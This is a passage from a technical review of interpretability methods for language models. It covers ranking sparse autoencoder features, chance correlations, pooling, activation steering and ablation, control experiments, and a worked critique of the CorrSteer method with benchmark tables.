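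A third score comes from unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, rank features by Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood of the data depends on a parameter. The parameters here are feature $j$'s decoder weights. If the activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ in each of its $n$ dimensions, the total Fisher information for those weights is

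$$\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}_j)=\frac{n}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)^2\right]$$

Since $n$ and $s$ are the same for every feature, this amounts to ranking by mean squared activation. Squaring gives extra weight to strong firing, so a feature that fires at 10 on one token in 100 scores the same as one that fires at 1 on every token. The method, DSG, computes the ratio of each feature's importance on texts containing the unwanted knowledge to its importance on ordinary texts. It keeps the features with the highest ratios (the top 5% in the biology experiments), then selects those with the highest scores on the texts containing the unwanted knowledge.

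Muhamed and colleagues say this needs only forward runs of the model, but Cho and colleagues say it also needs backward computation. An earlier method by Farrell and colleagues ranked features by how often they fire. With the same kind of intervention, the new ranking reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 8% more on average, with similar performance on general knowledge.

Four invented features on six responses show how far the scores can disagree:

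| Feature | Values without the behaviour | Values with it | Mean difference | Pearson r | Mutual information (bits) | Mean square with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Ten times larger | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 0.87 | 1 | 467 |
| Middle values | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always active | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 36.7 |

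The "middle values" feature predicts the behaviour perfectly, but its correlation is zero because both low and high values go with the absence of the behaviour. It would be awkward to use for steering, since neither raising nor lowering it moves every response towards the behaviour. The "always active" feature has a large mean square despite a weak relation to the label. Dividing this by its mean square without the behaviour gives only 1.4, so a ratio is more useful than the raw score.

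The mutual information in the table comes from counting exact values, which works only in a toy example. If a feature took a different value on every response, counting would give it a full bit of mutual information whatever the labels were. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an estimator designed for continuous values.

### How chance produces false candidates

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, shows how well features can score by luck under Pearson correlation. If a feature has no relation to the label, its correlation over $n$ samples is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $N$ independent features, the chance that all of them stay below $t/\sqrt{n}$ is $\Phi(t)^N$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Setting this to one half for 16,000 features gives $t \approx 3.93$, so the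 typical largest correlation is

$$\frac{3.93}{\sqrt{100}}\approx 0.39 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{3.93}{\sqrt{4000}}\approx 0.06$$

With 100 samples, about 22 of the 16,000 unrelated features would have correlations above 0.3, so a feature whose true correlation was 0.3 would be hard to pick out. With 4,000 samples, no unrelated feature would plausibly come near 0.3. Searching more features matters much less than having fewer samples. Across all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the largest correlation expected by chance rises only to about 0.46 with 100 samples and 0.07 with 4,000.

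Sparse features can reach high correlations by chance more often than the normal approximation suggests, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 responses are refusals and a feature fires on a single response. If that response happens to be a refusal, the correlation is 0.44. A feature unrelated to refusal has a 5% chance of this, so if 1,000 such features each fire exactly once, about 50 will reach 0.44.

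Shuffling the labels and repeating the ranking is a better check than the formula because it keeps the real sparsity of the features. Cho and colleagues did this on MMLU and report a correlation of 0.038 in one layer and none above their threshold in the others. That is lower than 0.06, possibly because many features never fire on the answer token and so can't produce a high correlation by chance. But their ranking discards values below the threshold, so it doesn't directly test the formula.

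Zhao and colleagues found that steering improved as they increased the number of examples used to estimate mutual information from 8 to 128, and only slightly after that. Their SAEs have 131,072 features, so by the same calculation, chance correlations could reach about 0.39 with 128 examples. The strongest real features may have had correlations well above that. Steering can also work with some false candidates in the set, so good performance doesn't show that all the candidates are real.

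Checking the top features on held-out data removes most of these chance correlations, since an unrelated feature's expected correlation there is zero. However, a feature that correlates with the behaviour through a confound will pass both this check and the shuffling test.

### How pooling changes the ranking

The formulas above need one value per response, and pooling is the step that combines a feature's activations on many tokens into that value. For a response of $T$ tokens, with $f_i(x_t)$ the feature's activation on token $t$, the maximum and the mean are

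$$z_i^{\max}=\max_t f_i(x_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_i^{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_i(x_t)$$

Cho and colleagues describe all-token pooling as aggregating the contributions from every position. When the answer is a single token, the maximum and the mean are the same.

Taking a feature's maximum activation over a response favours features that fire strongly at some point, however briefly, while taking the mean favours sustained activity and depends on the response's length. Suppose a feature fires at 9 on one token in each of two successful responses, which have 50 and 200 tokens, and never fires in two failures. The maximum is 9 for both successes, so its correlation with success is 1. The means are 0.18 and 0.045, which lowers the correlation to 0.76, even though the feature fires in both successes and neither failure.

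Taking the maximum creates a different length problem. Suppose refusals have 50 tokens, other answers have 200, and a feature unrelated to refusal fires at the same strength on a random 1% of tokens. It will fire at least once in about 39% of refusals and 87% of the other answers. If half the responses are refusals, the feature's maximum will have a correlation of about −0.49 with refusal, although its expected mean activation is the same in both groups. If all-token pooling sums the activations, length affects it even more directly, because the sum for a feature that fires equally on every token is proportional to response length.

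Reading a single position avoids combining tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews better than the maximum across tokens did, in all three models they tested. They read finished texts, where the last token can draw on everything before it. Their result may not hold for SAE features recorded while a model writes, since a feature that matters early in a response may be inactive by the end.

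### What a high rank establishes

All of these scores use only activations and labels. They do not measure how later layers use a feature, which determines whether it affects the output. A feature that no later layer uses can therefore rank as high as one that drives the behaviour.

The causal argument for Fisher information runs into the same limit. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the effect of setting feature $j$ to zero is proportional to

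$$\lVert u_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_j(x)^2\right]$$

where $u_j$ is the change in the model's output per unit of the feature. The proof assumes that the output responds linearly to the feature and that $u_j$ is the same in every context. The ranking measures only the second factor. Dividing a feature's score on unwanted texts by its score on ordinary ones cancels $u_j$ for that feature, but doesn't reveal whether $u_j$ is large, small or zero.

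Methods that rank features by their measured or estimated effect on the output take the later layers into account. Under the rules described here, however, a high rank shows only that the candidate is associated with the label in one dataset, not whether the model uses it to produce the behaviour.

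## Intervening and testing for a causal effect

In stage two, researchers change a candidate feature while the model runs and compare the output with that of the unedited model. A difference doesn't by itself show that the feature causes the behaviour, because a large change in almost any direction alters what a model writes. The lack of a difference doesn't rule the feature out either, because a second mechanism in the model may produce the same behaviour. The conclusions an experiment supports depend on the type of edit, its strength and the comparisons made.

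### Ways to edit an activation

Adding a vector, $x + \alpha d$, shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever its value was before. Clamping instead sets an SAE feature to a chosen value $c$. The decoder contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, so changing the feature's value to $c$ means adding the difference:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

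In the toy dictionary from the first section, the apology feature has direction (0, 1) and a value of 1.5 on the activation (3, 2). Clamping the feature to 5 adds 3.5 × (0, 1) and gives (3, 5.5). On a token where the feature is already at 5, clamping changes nothing, whereas adding the same vector would raise the feature to 8.5. In a real SAE the decoder directions overlap, so clamping one feature also changes the measured values of others.

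Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along a direction. For a direction $d$ of length one, this is a projection:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

With $x = (3, 2)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 3.4 and the result is (0.96, −0.72), which has no component along $d$. Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, since most features are at zero on most tokens, but it may be a strange value for other directions. If the component along $d$ is about 8 on refused prompts and 6 on answered ones, setting it to zero creates a state that the model reaches on neither. A gentler version sets the component to its average, using the mean activation $\mu$:

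$$x' = x - ((x - \mu) \cdot d)\,d$$

All of these edits move the activation in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* instead moves it along a curve fitted to real activations. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Averaging the activations for each correct answer gives seven points, which form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fit a smooth curve $s(u)$ through these points, where $u$ is the position along the curve, and compare two paths from a starting activation $h_0$ to a target $h_1$:

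$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1$$

$$\pi_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, they replace the model's activation with each point on the path and record the probability of each day. Suppose the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the curved path would be midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from the activation for any day.

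The model's outputs were consistent with this. Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, whereas steering along the straight line made it jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes go to unrelated tokens. On a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, the curve scored 0.34 and the line 0.93. For months, letters and ages, the curve's score was also at most a little over a third of the line's. In a reverse test, the researchers searched for activations that would reproduce the normal sequence of outputs, and the resulting paths were closer to the fitted curve than the straight line was.

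Both paths have the same endpoints, so the advantage comes from the intermediate states. The method also needs a concept whose values have a known arrangement, and enough examples of each value to fit the curve. It is less clear how to fit such a curve for refusal or sycophancy.

### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

The edit must come early enough for later layers to act on it. *Many Are My Names* steers at layers 9, 17 and 22 of a 34-layer model and leaves out layer 29, where preliminary steering had little effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes the more systematic approach of testing every layer, using mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The model chooses between two answers, and the score is the probability it gives to the one that shows the behaviour. Raj first steers every layer at strengths of −1 and +1, then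 tries nine strengths from −2 to 2 at the nine layers around the most responsive one. The chosen layer has the largest combined gain from raising and lowering the behaviour.

The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. Choosing a layer because it worked in another model is therefore unreliable, even at the same relative depth.

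The choice of which tokens to steer can also affect the result. Raj steers from the start of the answer onwards, while *Many Are My Names* steers every token, including the prompt. It reports four features that made a role-playing model revert to its usual assistant voice. In longer conversations, three of them still did this after the model had adopted its role, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. Steering only the generated tokens would have missed the effect, so a test can fail because the researcher steered the wrong tokens.

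The strength $\alpha$ is hard to compare across layers because activations vary in length. If a steering vector has length 10, a strength of 2 moves an activation of length 100 by 20% of its length, but an activation of length 1,000 by only 2%. Raj rescales the vectors at each layer to a common length $m$ and reports the relative strength

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,m}{r}$$

where $r$ is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. This makes settings easier to compare, but it doesn't determine which strength is acceptable.

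### Limiting the loss of capability

A stronger push usually changes the behaviour more and does more damage to everything else. Raj therefore chooses the strength with the largest gain in behaviour that keeps the loss of accuracy within a fixed budget. The losses come from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). For each benchmark $k$, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy. A strength is acceptable under budget $\varepsilon$ if

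$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

Using the lower bound rather than the measured change guards against settings that look harmless only because of sampling error. The chosen layer and strength then stay fixed for a final test on new behavioural questions and new benchmark questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases:

| Accuracy loss allowed | Cases with an acceptable, useful strength | Cases that also passed the final test |
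|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effects carried over to new questions much more reliably than the capability limits did. Across the 109 distinct settings, the average gain was 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Of the 24 settings under the 1-point limit, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit.

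Some of those failures are probably due to noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering switches 5% of answers between correct and incorrect, with equal numbers in each direction. On 1,500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, or about 0.6 points. The lower confidence bound would then be about 1 point below zero even though steering caused no net loss. With so few questions, it is very hard to confirm that a loss is within a 1-point budget, so the higher pass rate at 3 points isn't good evidence that most settings reduce accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

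A budget also protects only the abilities it measures. Under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.24 points. The test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, but the average is too large to ignore. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 6.63% on Wikipedia articles, and stronger interventions tended to do more harm. The three protected benchmarks only require choosing between options, so they may miss damage that builds up over a longer response.

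### What addition and ablation establish

If adding a direction produces the behaviour, adding that amount is sufficient to cause it on those prompts. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering. Ablation removes the direction to test whether it is necessary. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on something in that direction. In the earlier example with 50 refused and 50 answered prompts, a researcher would add the direction on the answered prompts and ablate it on the refused ones.

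Adding a direction and ablating it can lead to different conclusions. If adding it produces the behaviour but ablating it changes nothing, the model can respond to the direction but doesn't depend on it in that context. The reverse can happen when the behaviour needs several conditions at once, because removing one stops the behaviour but adding one isn't enough to start it.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the removal test for directions found by a probe. It tests whether BERT, an earlier language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it, uses the grammatical information that probes can detect in its activations. Removing one probe's directions often leaves enough information for a second probe to succeed, so the method trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats until a new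 probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the edited activations.

This can remove a large part of the activation, so they also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
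|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and the like | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the most common label, yet removing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property. The correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero, but with only six properties this is weak evidence, and the phrase results are more convincing.

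The collapse in accuracy after removing the directions for grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because its activations have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 leaves little to work with. The evidence for broad parts of speech is stronger, because removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, while removing the targeted ones lowered it by 32. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for every property except grammatical relations, which suggests that removing the directions for grammatical relations had removed other information too.

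Even the phrase result depends on the task. In the experiment above, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, baseline accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. A failed ablation therefore shows only that the model didn't need the information for that task at that layer.

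### Controls

A steering vector might change a behaviour simply because it disturbs the model. Raj compares each of the 109 settings with 20 directions of each of these kinds:

- random directions of the same length as the steering vector;
- random directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does;
- directions computed from the same contrast pairs after randomly swapping which answer counts as showing the behaviour.

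Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, because later layers may respond strongly to some directions and barely at all to others. To match the disturbance, Raj measures how far steering changes the next-token probabilities on 48 prompts from the other six behaviours. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $p_0$ and $p_{\text{steered}}$ are the probabilities before and after steering:

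$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p_0(w)\,\log\frac{p_0(w)}{p_{\text{steered}}(w)}$$

A search then adjusts the strength of each random direction until its divergence is within 10% of the steering vector's. Combining the results for the four models gives:

| Direction | Average gain (points) | Settings where the steering vector beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 12.4 | |
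| Random, equal length | 0.1 | 96% |
| Random, equal disturbance | 0.3 | 84% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 | 72% |

The controls have almost no effect on average, so general disturbance can't explain most of the gain. The 97.5th percentile is a rough estimate because each control has only 20 directions, and Raj treats the last column as descriptive rather than as a significance test.

Shuffled labels are a harder control than their average effect suggests. If every contrast pair had exactly the same difference $d$, shuffling would give a positive or negative multiple of $d$, which rescaling would turn into $d$ or $-d$. Half the shuffled directions would then match the steering vector and half would point the opposite way, so their effects would average about zero. Real pairs differ from one another, but the shuffled directions can still contain much of the original direction. This may partly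 explain why the steering vector stood out less clearly against them.

A dose-response curve provides a different check. If a direction controls a behaviour, the effect should generally grow with the strength and reverse when the sign does, at least until the model starts to break down. Raj had the models write free text under negative, zero and positive steering, and an AI judge scored each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour:

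| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy follows the expected order, but hallucination rises whether the vector is added or subtracted, as it would if steering made the model generally less accurate. Testing only one positive strength would have made the hallucination vector appear to work. Cho and colleagues also vary the strength and run controls for CorrSteer, which the next section covers.

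The free-text results also show why fresh prompts are necessary. The vectors' effects on multiple-choice answers had held up on new questions, but the effects for refusal and hallucination didn't carry over cleanly to written responses. Steering may still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts in ways that are not visible in the averages.

### An example: the language axis

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) combines addition, ablation and random directions to test whether a direction that separates two languages also controls which language a model writes in. The main model, Qwen 3.5-2B, has 24 layers. For each layer, Srivastav computes the principal components of the activations on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and keeps the one that best separates the languages, relative to the spread within each language.

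The steering formula is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis. A strength of 1 therefore moves an average English activation to the average Chinese position. The outcome is the fraction of Chinese characters in the response:

| Prompt and edit | Layer | Fraction of Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|
| English, no edit | | 0.000 |
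| English, steered towards Chinese at strength 5 | 18 | 0.994 |
| English, random direction of equal length | 18 | 0.027 |
| Chinese, no edit | | 0.890 |
| Chinese, steered towards English | 18 | 0.001 |
| Chinese, random direction of equal length | 18 | 0.866 |
| Chinese, axis ablated | early and middle | 0.890 |
| Chinese, axis ablated | 24 | 0.176 |

The steering results are strong evidence that the axis is sufficient to change the language, since random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The effect also extends beyond switching scripts. Srivastav repeated the experiment with Spanish, which uses nearly the same alphabet as English, and the best settings produced text that a language classifier scored as Spanish with a probability of 1.000. But outside the final layer, the settings that gave the most fluent Chinese and English used two to three times the natural distance between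 the languages.

The evidence for necessity is weaker. Steering from Chinese to English worked across the middle layers, but ablating the axis there left the output in Chinese. Only ablation at the final layer had a large effect, and steering at that layer tended to make the text collapse into repetition. Srivastav reports random controls for steering but not for ablation, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from removing the language signal and how much from disturbing a fragile layer.

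Srivastav interprets the switch to English after ablation as evidence that English is the model's default. But the ablation sets the position on the axis to the average of the English and Chinese activations, so the result could simply mean that the point at which the model switches languages is closer to the Chinese side. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, showed the same pattern, with the fraction falling from 0.934 to 0.26 after ablation at its last layer. In its late layers, random directions also partly changed the language, so the effect was less specific there.

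Steering the output language can also change the content. In one example, Qwen's unsteered Chinese response correctly stated that Bob Dylan won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering at layer 18, the response was in fluent English but denied this. One example can't show how often this happens, but a measure of only the output language would count the steered response as a success.

### Backup mechanisms and general damage

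Ablating features one at a time can miss a real cause if the behaviour has more than one. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two features exceeds 1, and both features are at 2 on harmful requests. Ablating either one leaves the sum at 2, so the model still refuses. Ablating both stops the refusals. A researcher who tested the features only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither causes refusal.

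The backup can also be inactive until the ablation happens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts of a model compensated for a removed part. To explain the language results, especially for Spanish, Srivastav similarly suggests that several directions carry information about the language, so removing one doesn't erase it. Researchers can reveal such backups by ablating features in groups or by repeating the removal until no probe can detect the information. But removing more directions also removes more unrelated information, as happened with grammatical relations in BERT.

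Strong steering can damage a model in a way that looks like success. Suppose a model gives the answer that shows a behaviour on 20% of two-choice questions. Steering that makes it guess at random will raise this to 50%. Steering in the opposite direction would reveal the damage if it also raised the score. It also helps to measure the quality of the model's open-ended text, as Srivastav did by tracking repetition.

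### Activating a pathway the model does not normally use

An intervention can change the output in the intended way through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this for patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another prompt. For a direction $v$ of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

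Activation patching is similar to clamping, except that the value comes from another prompt. One toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

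The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. Patching along this direction from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same output as an input of 5 would give, although $h_3$ is still 1. The variation in $h_1$ has changed $h_2$, which never happens in normal use.

Such a direction could pass both stages of the usual method, because it correlates with the input and changing it changes the output. Ablation doesn't reveal the problem here either, because projecting out $v$ turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, which gives an output of zero, the same as ablating $h_3$.

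Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, so that the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers patched from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, using directions that they had optimised to change the model's answer. The table shows how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% would eliminate it:

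| What they patched at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction in the feed-forward activation had a useful effect, but replacing the whole activation did not. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that can't influence the output. They conclude that replacing the direction had activated a dormant pathway. The layer could instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they find it implausible that this would happen in as many layers as their argument predicts. They also argue that the residual stream, where most steering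 takes place, is less prone to the problem.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They expect even a faithful direction to include a part that has no effect on the output, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. To show this, they apply the same check to $h_3$ in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject $h_3$.

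That calculation depends on leaving the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) shorter than the length of one that the patching formula assumes. Rescaling it to that length restores the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it does the opposite. Their broader criticism still holds, because the rescaled check also gives 5 for the misleading direction. The connected parts of the two directions differ only in length, so the rescaled check can't distinguish between them in this network.

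The GPT-2 evidence is also disputed. Wu and colleagues regard a change in 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the model solves 91.6% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes nearly half the preference is significant. On either view, the result is poor evidence that the feed-forward layer normally carries the information. The clearest reason for doubt is that patching the whole layer had no effect, a comparison that doesn't depend on the disputed check.

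### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering can also put a model in a state that no prompt would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, a steered activation almost surely doesn't exactly match the activation from any prompt. With a fixed vocabulary and a limited prompt length, there are finitely many possible prompts, and they produce finitely many points in a continuous space. A steering vector would need exactly the right length and direction to move one of these points onto another. The proof covers mean-difference vectors. Even if someone chose a vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

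They tested this on three models of roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer, with an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back. The algorithm assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so it couldn't rule out that a longer prompt would produce the steered activations.

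Exact matching is a very strict standard. Even adding a vector a billionth of the usual length would produce an activation that exactly matches no prompt's, though the output would hardly change. The interpretation of a steering experiment depends on how close the steered activation comes to natural ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but the distances they measured suggest that ordinary steering vectors move activations more than negligibly away from natural ones.

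If an intervention produces activations unlike those the model normally has, its effect still shows how later layers respond to them, but it is weaker evidence about how the model produces the behaviour on its own. Using the smallest steering strength that works keeps the activations closer to normal. Replacing the component along a direction with its average also helps, since that value is within the usual range, though its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

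## A worked case: selecting features by correlation with correct answers

CorrSteer selects SAE features whose activity correlates with correct answers, then adds their decoder directions while the model generates. Cho and colleagues, who presented the method at ICML in 2026, conclude from the improved scores that the retained features causally influence performance. They list the selected features and report several controls, so readers can check how far the evidence supports this conclusion.

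### From scored answers to a steering vector

The main experiments use the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Cho and colleagues exclude the first layer because they consider most of its correlations spurious, and use the remaining 25. They correlate each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens with the response's mark, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They keep only features with a positive correlation as candidates.

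Each selected feature then needs a steering strength, which they call its coefficient. This is the feature's average activation over the successful responses:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|\{j : y_j = 1\}|}\sum_{j:\,y_j = 1} z_{i,j}$$

Here $z_{i,j}$ is feature $i$'s value on response $j$, and $y_j$ is the mark. A feature with values 1, 2 and 3 on three successful responses gets a coefficient of 2. At every generated token, the method adds the selected features' decoder directions $d_i$ to the residual stream of their own layer:

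$$x' = x + \sum_i c_i\,d_i$$

The whole pipeline, including evaluation, took 555 seconds for 4,000 samples on one consumer graphics card. Steering needs only the finished vectors, not the SAE.

The formula does not account for the feature's activation on failures. The "always active" feature in the earlier comparison of ranking scores averages 6 on successes and 5 on failures. Its coefficient is 6, so steering raises it to about 12 on a typical success, even though the two averages differ by only 1. This could easily matter on HarmBench, where Cho and colleagues found that the selected features are active on a large share of responses.

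Some selected features have labels that suit the task. On HarmBench, a layer-25 feature labelled "negative sentiments or refusals" has a correlation of 0.711 with refusing. Other features respond to forms of the verb "to be" (0.696) and first-person pronouns (0.699), which are common in sentences like "I am unable to help". The top feature in layer 1, labelled as responding to semicolons, reaches 0.692. At least some of these features probably respond to the wording of a refusal the model has already begun.

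### Three ways to choose the features

Cho and colleagues compare three variants:

- S adds the single feature with the highest correlation in any layer.
- A adds the highest-ranked feature from every layer.
- P starts with the features from A and keeps those that pass an intervention test on validation data.

The appendix defines the test in P. It steers with each feature alone and keeps the feature if accuracy exceeds that of the unsteered model:

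$$\text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(\{i\}) > \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(\varnothing)$$

P can reject features that work only in combination. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 2.5 points, and each of three features adds 1 point to the right answer. Together they would correct the answer, but P rejects all three because none is enough alone.

The rule also doesn't require a minimum improvement. A useless feature that changes answers at random, equally often for better and worse, would pass slightly less than half the time. So although P tests each feature's causal effect, the test is noisy.

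### Results on eight benchmarks

The benchmarks not yet described are MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question; SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions; XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them; and BBQ, which tests for social bias. BBQ's ambiguous questions lack the information needed to answer, so the right response is that one can't tell. The disambiguated versions supply it. The scores below are percentages, with standard deviations over five seeds (three for GSM8K):

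| Benchmark | Unsteered | S | P | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 ± 0.04 | 52.99 ± 0.47 | 54.70 ± 1.22 | 55.48 ± 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.40 ± 0.21 | 30.38 ± 0.08 | 30.63 ± 0.13 | 30.93 ± 0.19 |
| SimpleQA | 3.78 ± 0.17 | 3.68 ± 0.07 | 3.80 ± 0.14 | 3.74 ± 0.07 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 ± 0.21 | 62.39 ± 0.02 | 66.00 ± 2.15 | 62.06 ± 0.84 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.38 ± 0.14 | 75.70 ± 0.01 | 76.48 ± 0.64 | 76.53 ± 0.23 |
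| HarmBench (refusals) | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 66.08 ± 20.20 | 73.75 ± 8.84 |
| XSTest | 86.35 ± 0.32 | 86.77 ± 0.48 | 86.46 ± 0.37 | 86.98 ± 1.45 |
| GSM8K | 54.44 ± 0.35 | 53.63 ± 0.72 | 53.10 ± 0.74 | 40.34 ± 24.43 |

The gains are large on HarmBench, moderate on MMLU and ambiguous BBQ, and very small or absent elsewhere. HarmBench also has the clearest example of a high-ranking feature failing when tested by steering. The feature most correlated with refusal, at 0.779, is labelled as responding to rejected arguments in court cases, and steering with it alone did not change the average refusal rate.

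A scored higher than P on both MMLU and HarmBench, although only P filters features by intervention. If the runs are independent, these gaps are only 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors, so A may not be better. P's lead on ambiguous BBQ is nearly four standard errors. Whether or not A is better, a good score for A shows that a sum of up to 25 vectors works, but not which of those vectors matter.

Cho and colleagues also tested other selection rules in the same pipeline, using activations from generated tokens. Their results don't fully support their claim that correlation consistently outperforms mutual information. On MMLU, mutual information scored 54.97% with a standard deviation of 0.87, close to A's score. On ambiguous BBQ it scored 64.81%, higher than A and lower than P.

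The choice of pooling had a much larger effect. These figures come from a single seed:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Mean | Maximum | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.23 | 56.32 | 56.32 | 52.91 |
| HarmBench | 44.64 | 0.00 | 67.50 | 47.14 |
| XSTest | 86.35 | 53.65 | 87.30 | 86.35 |

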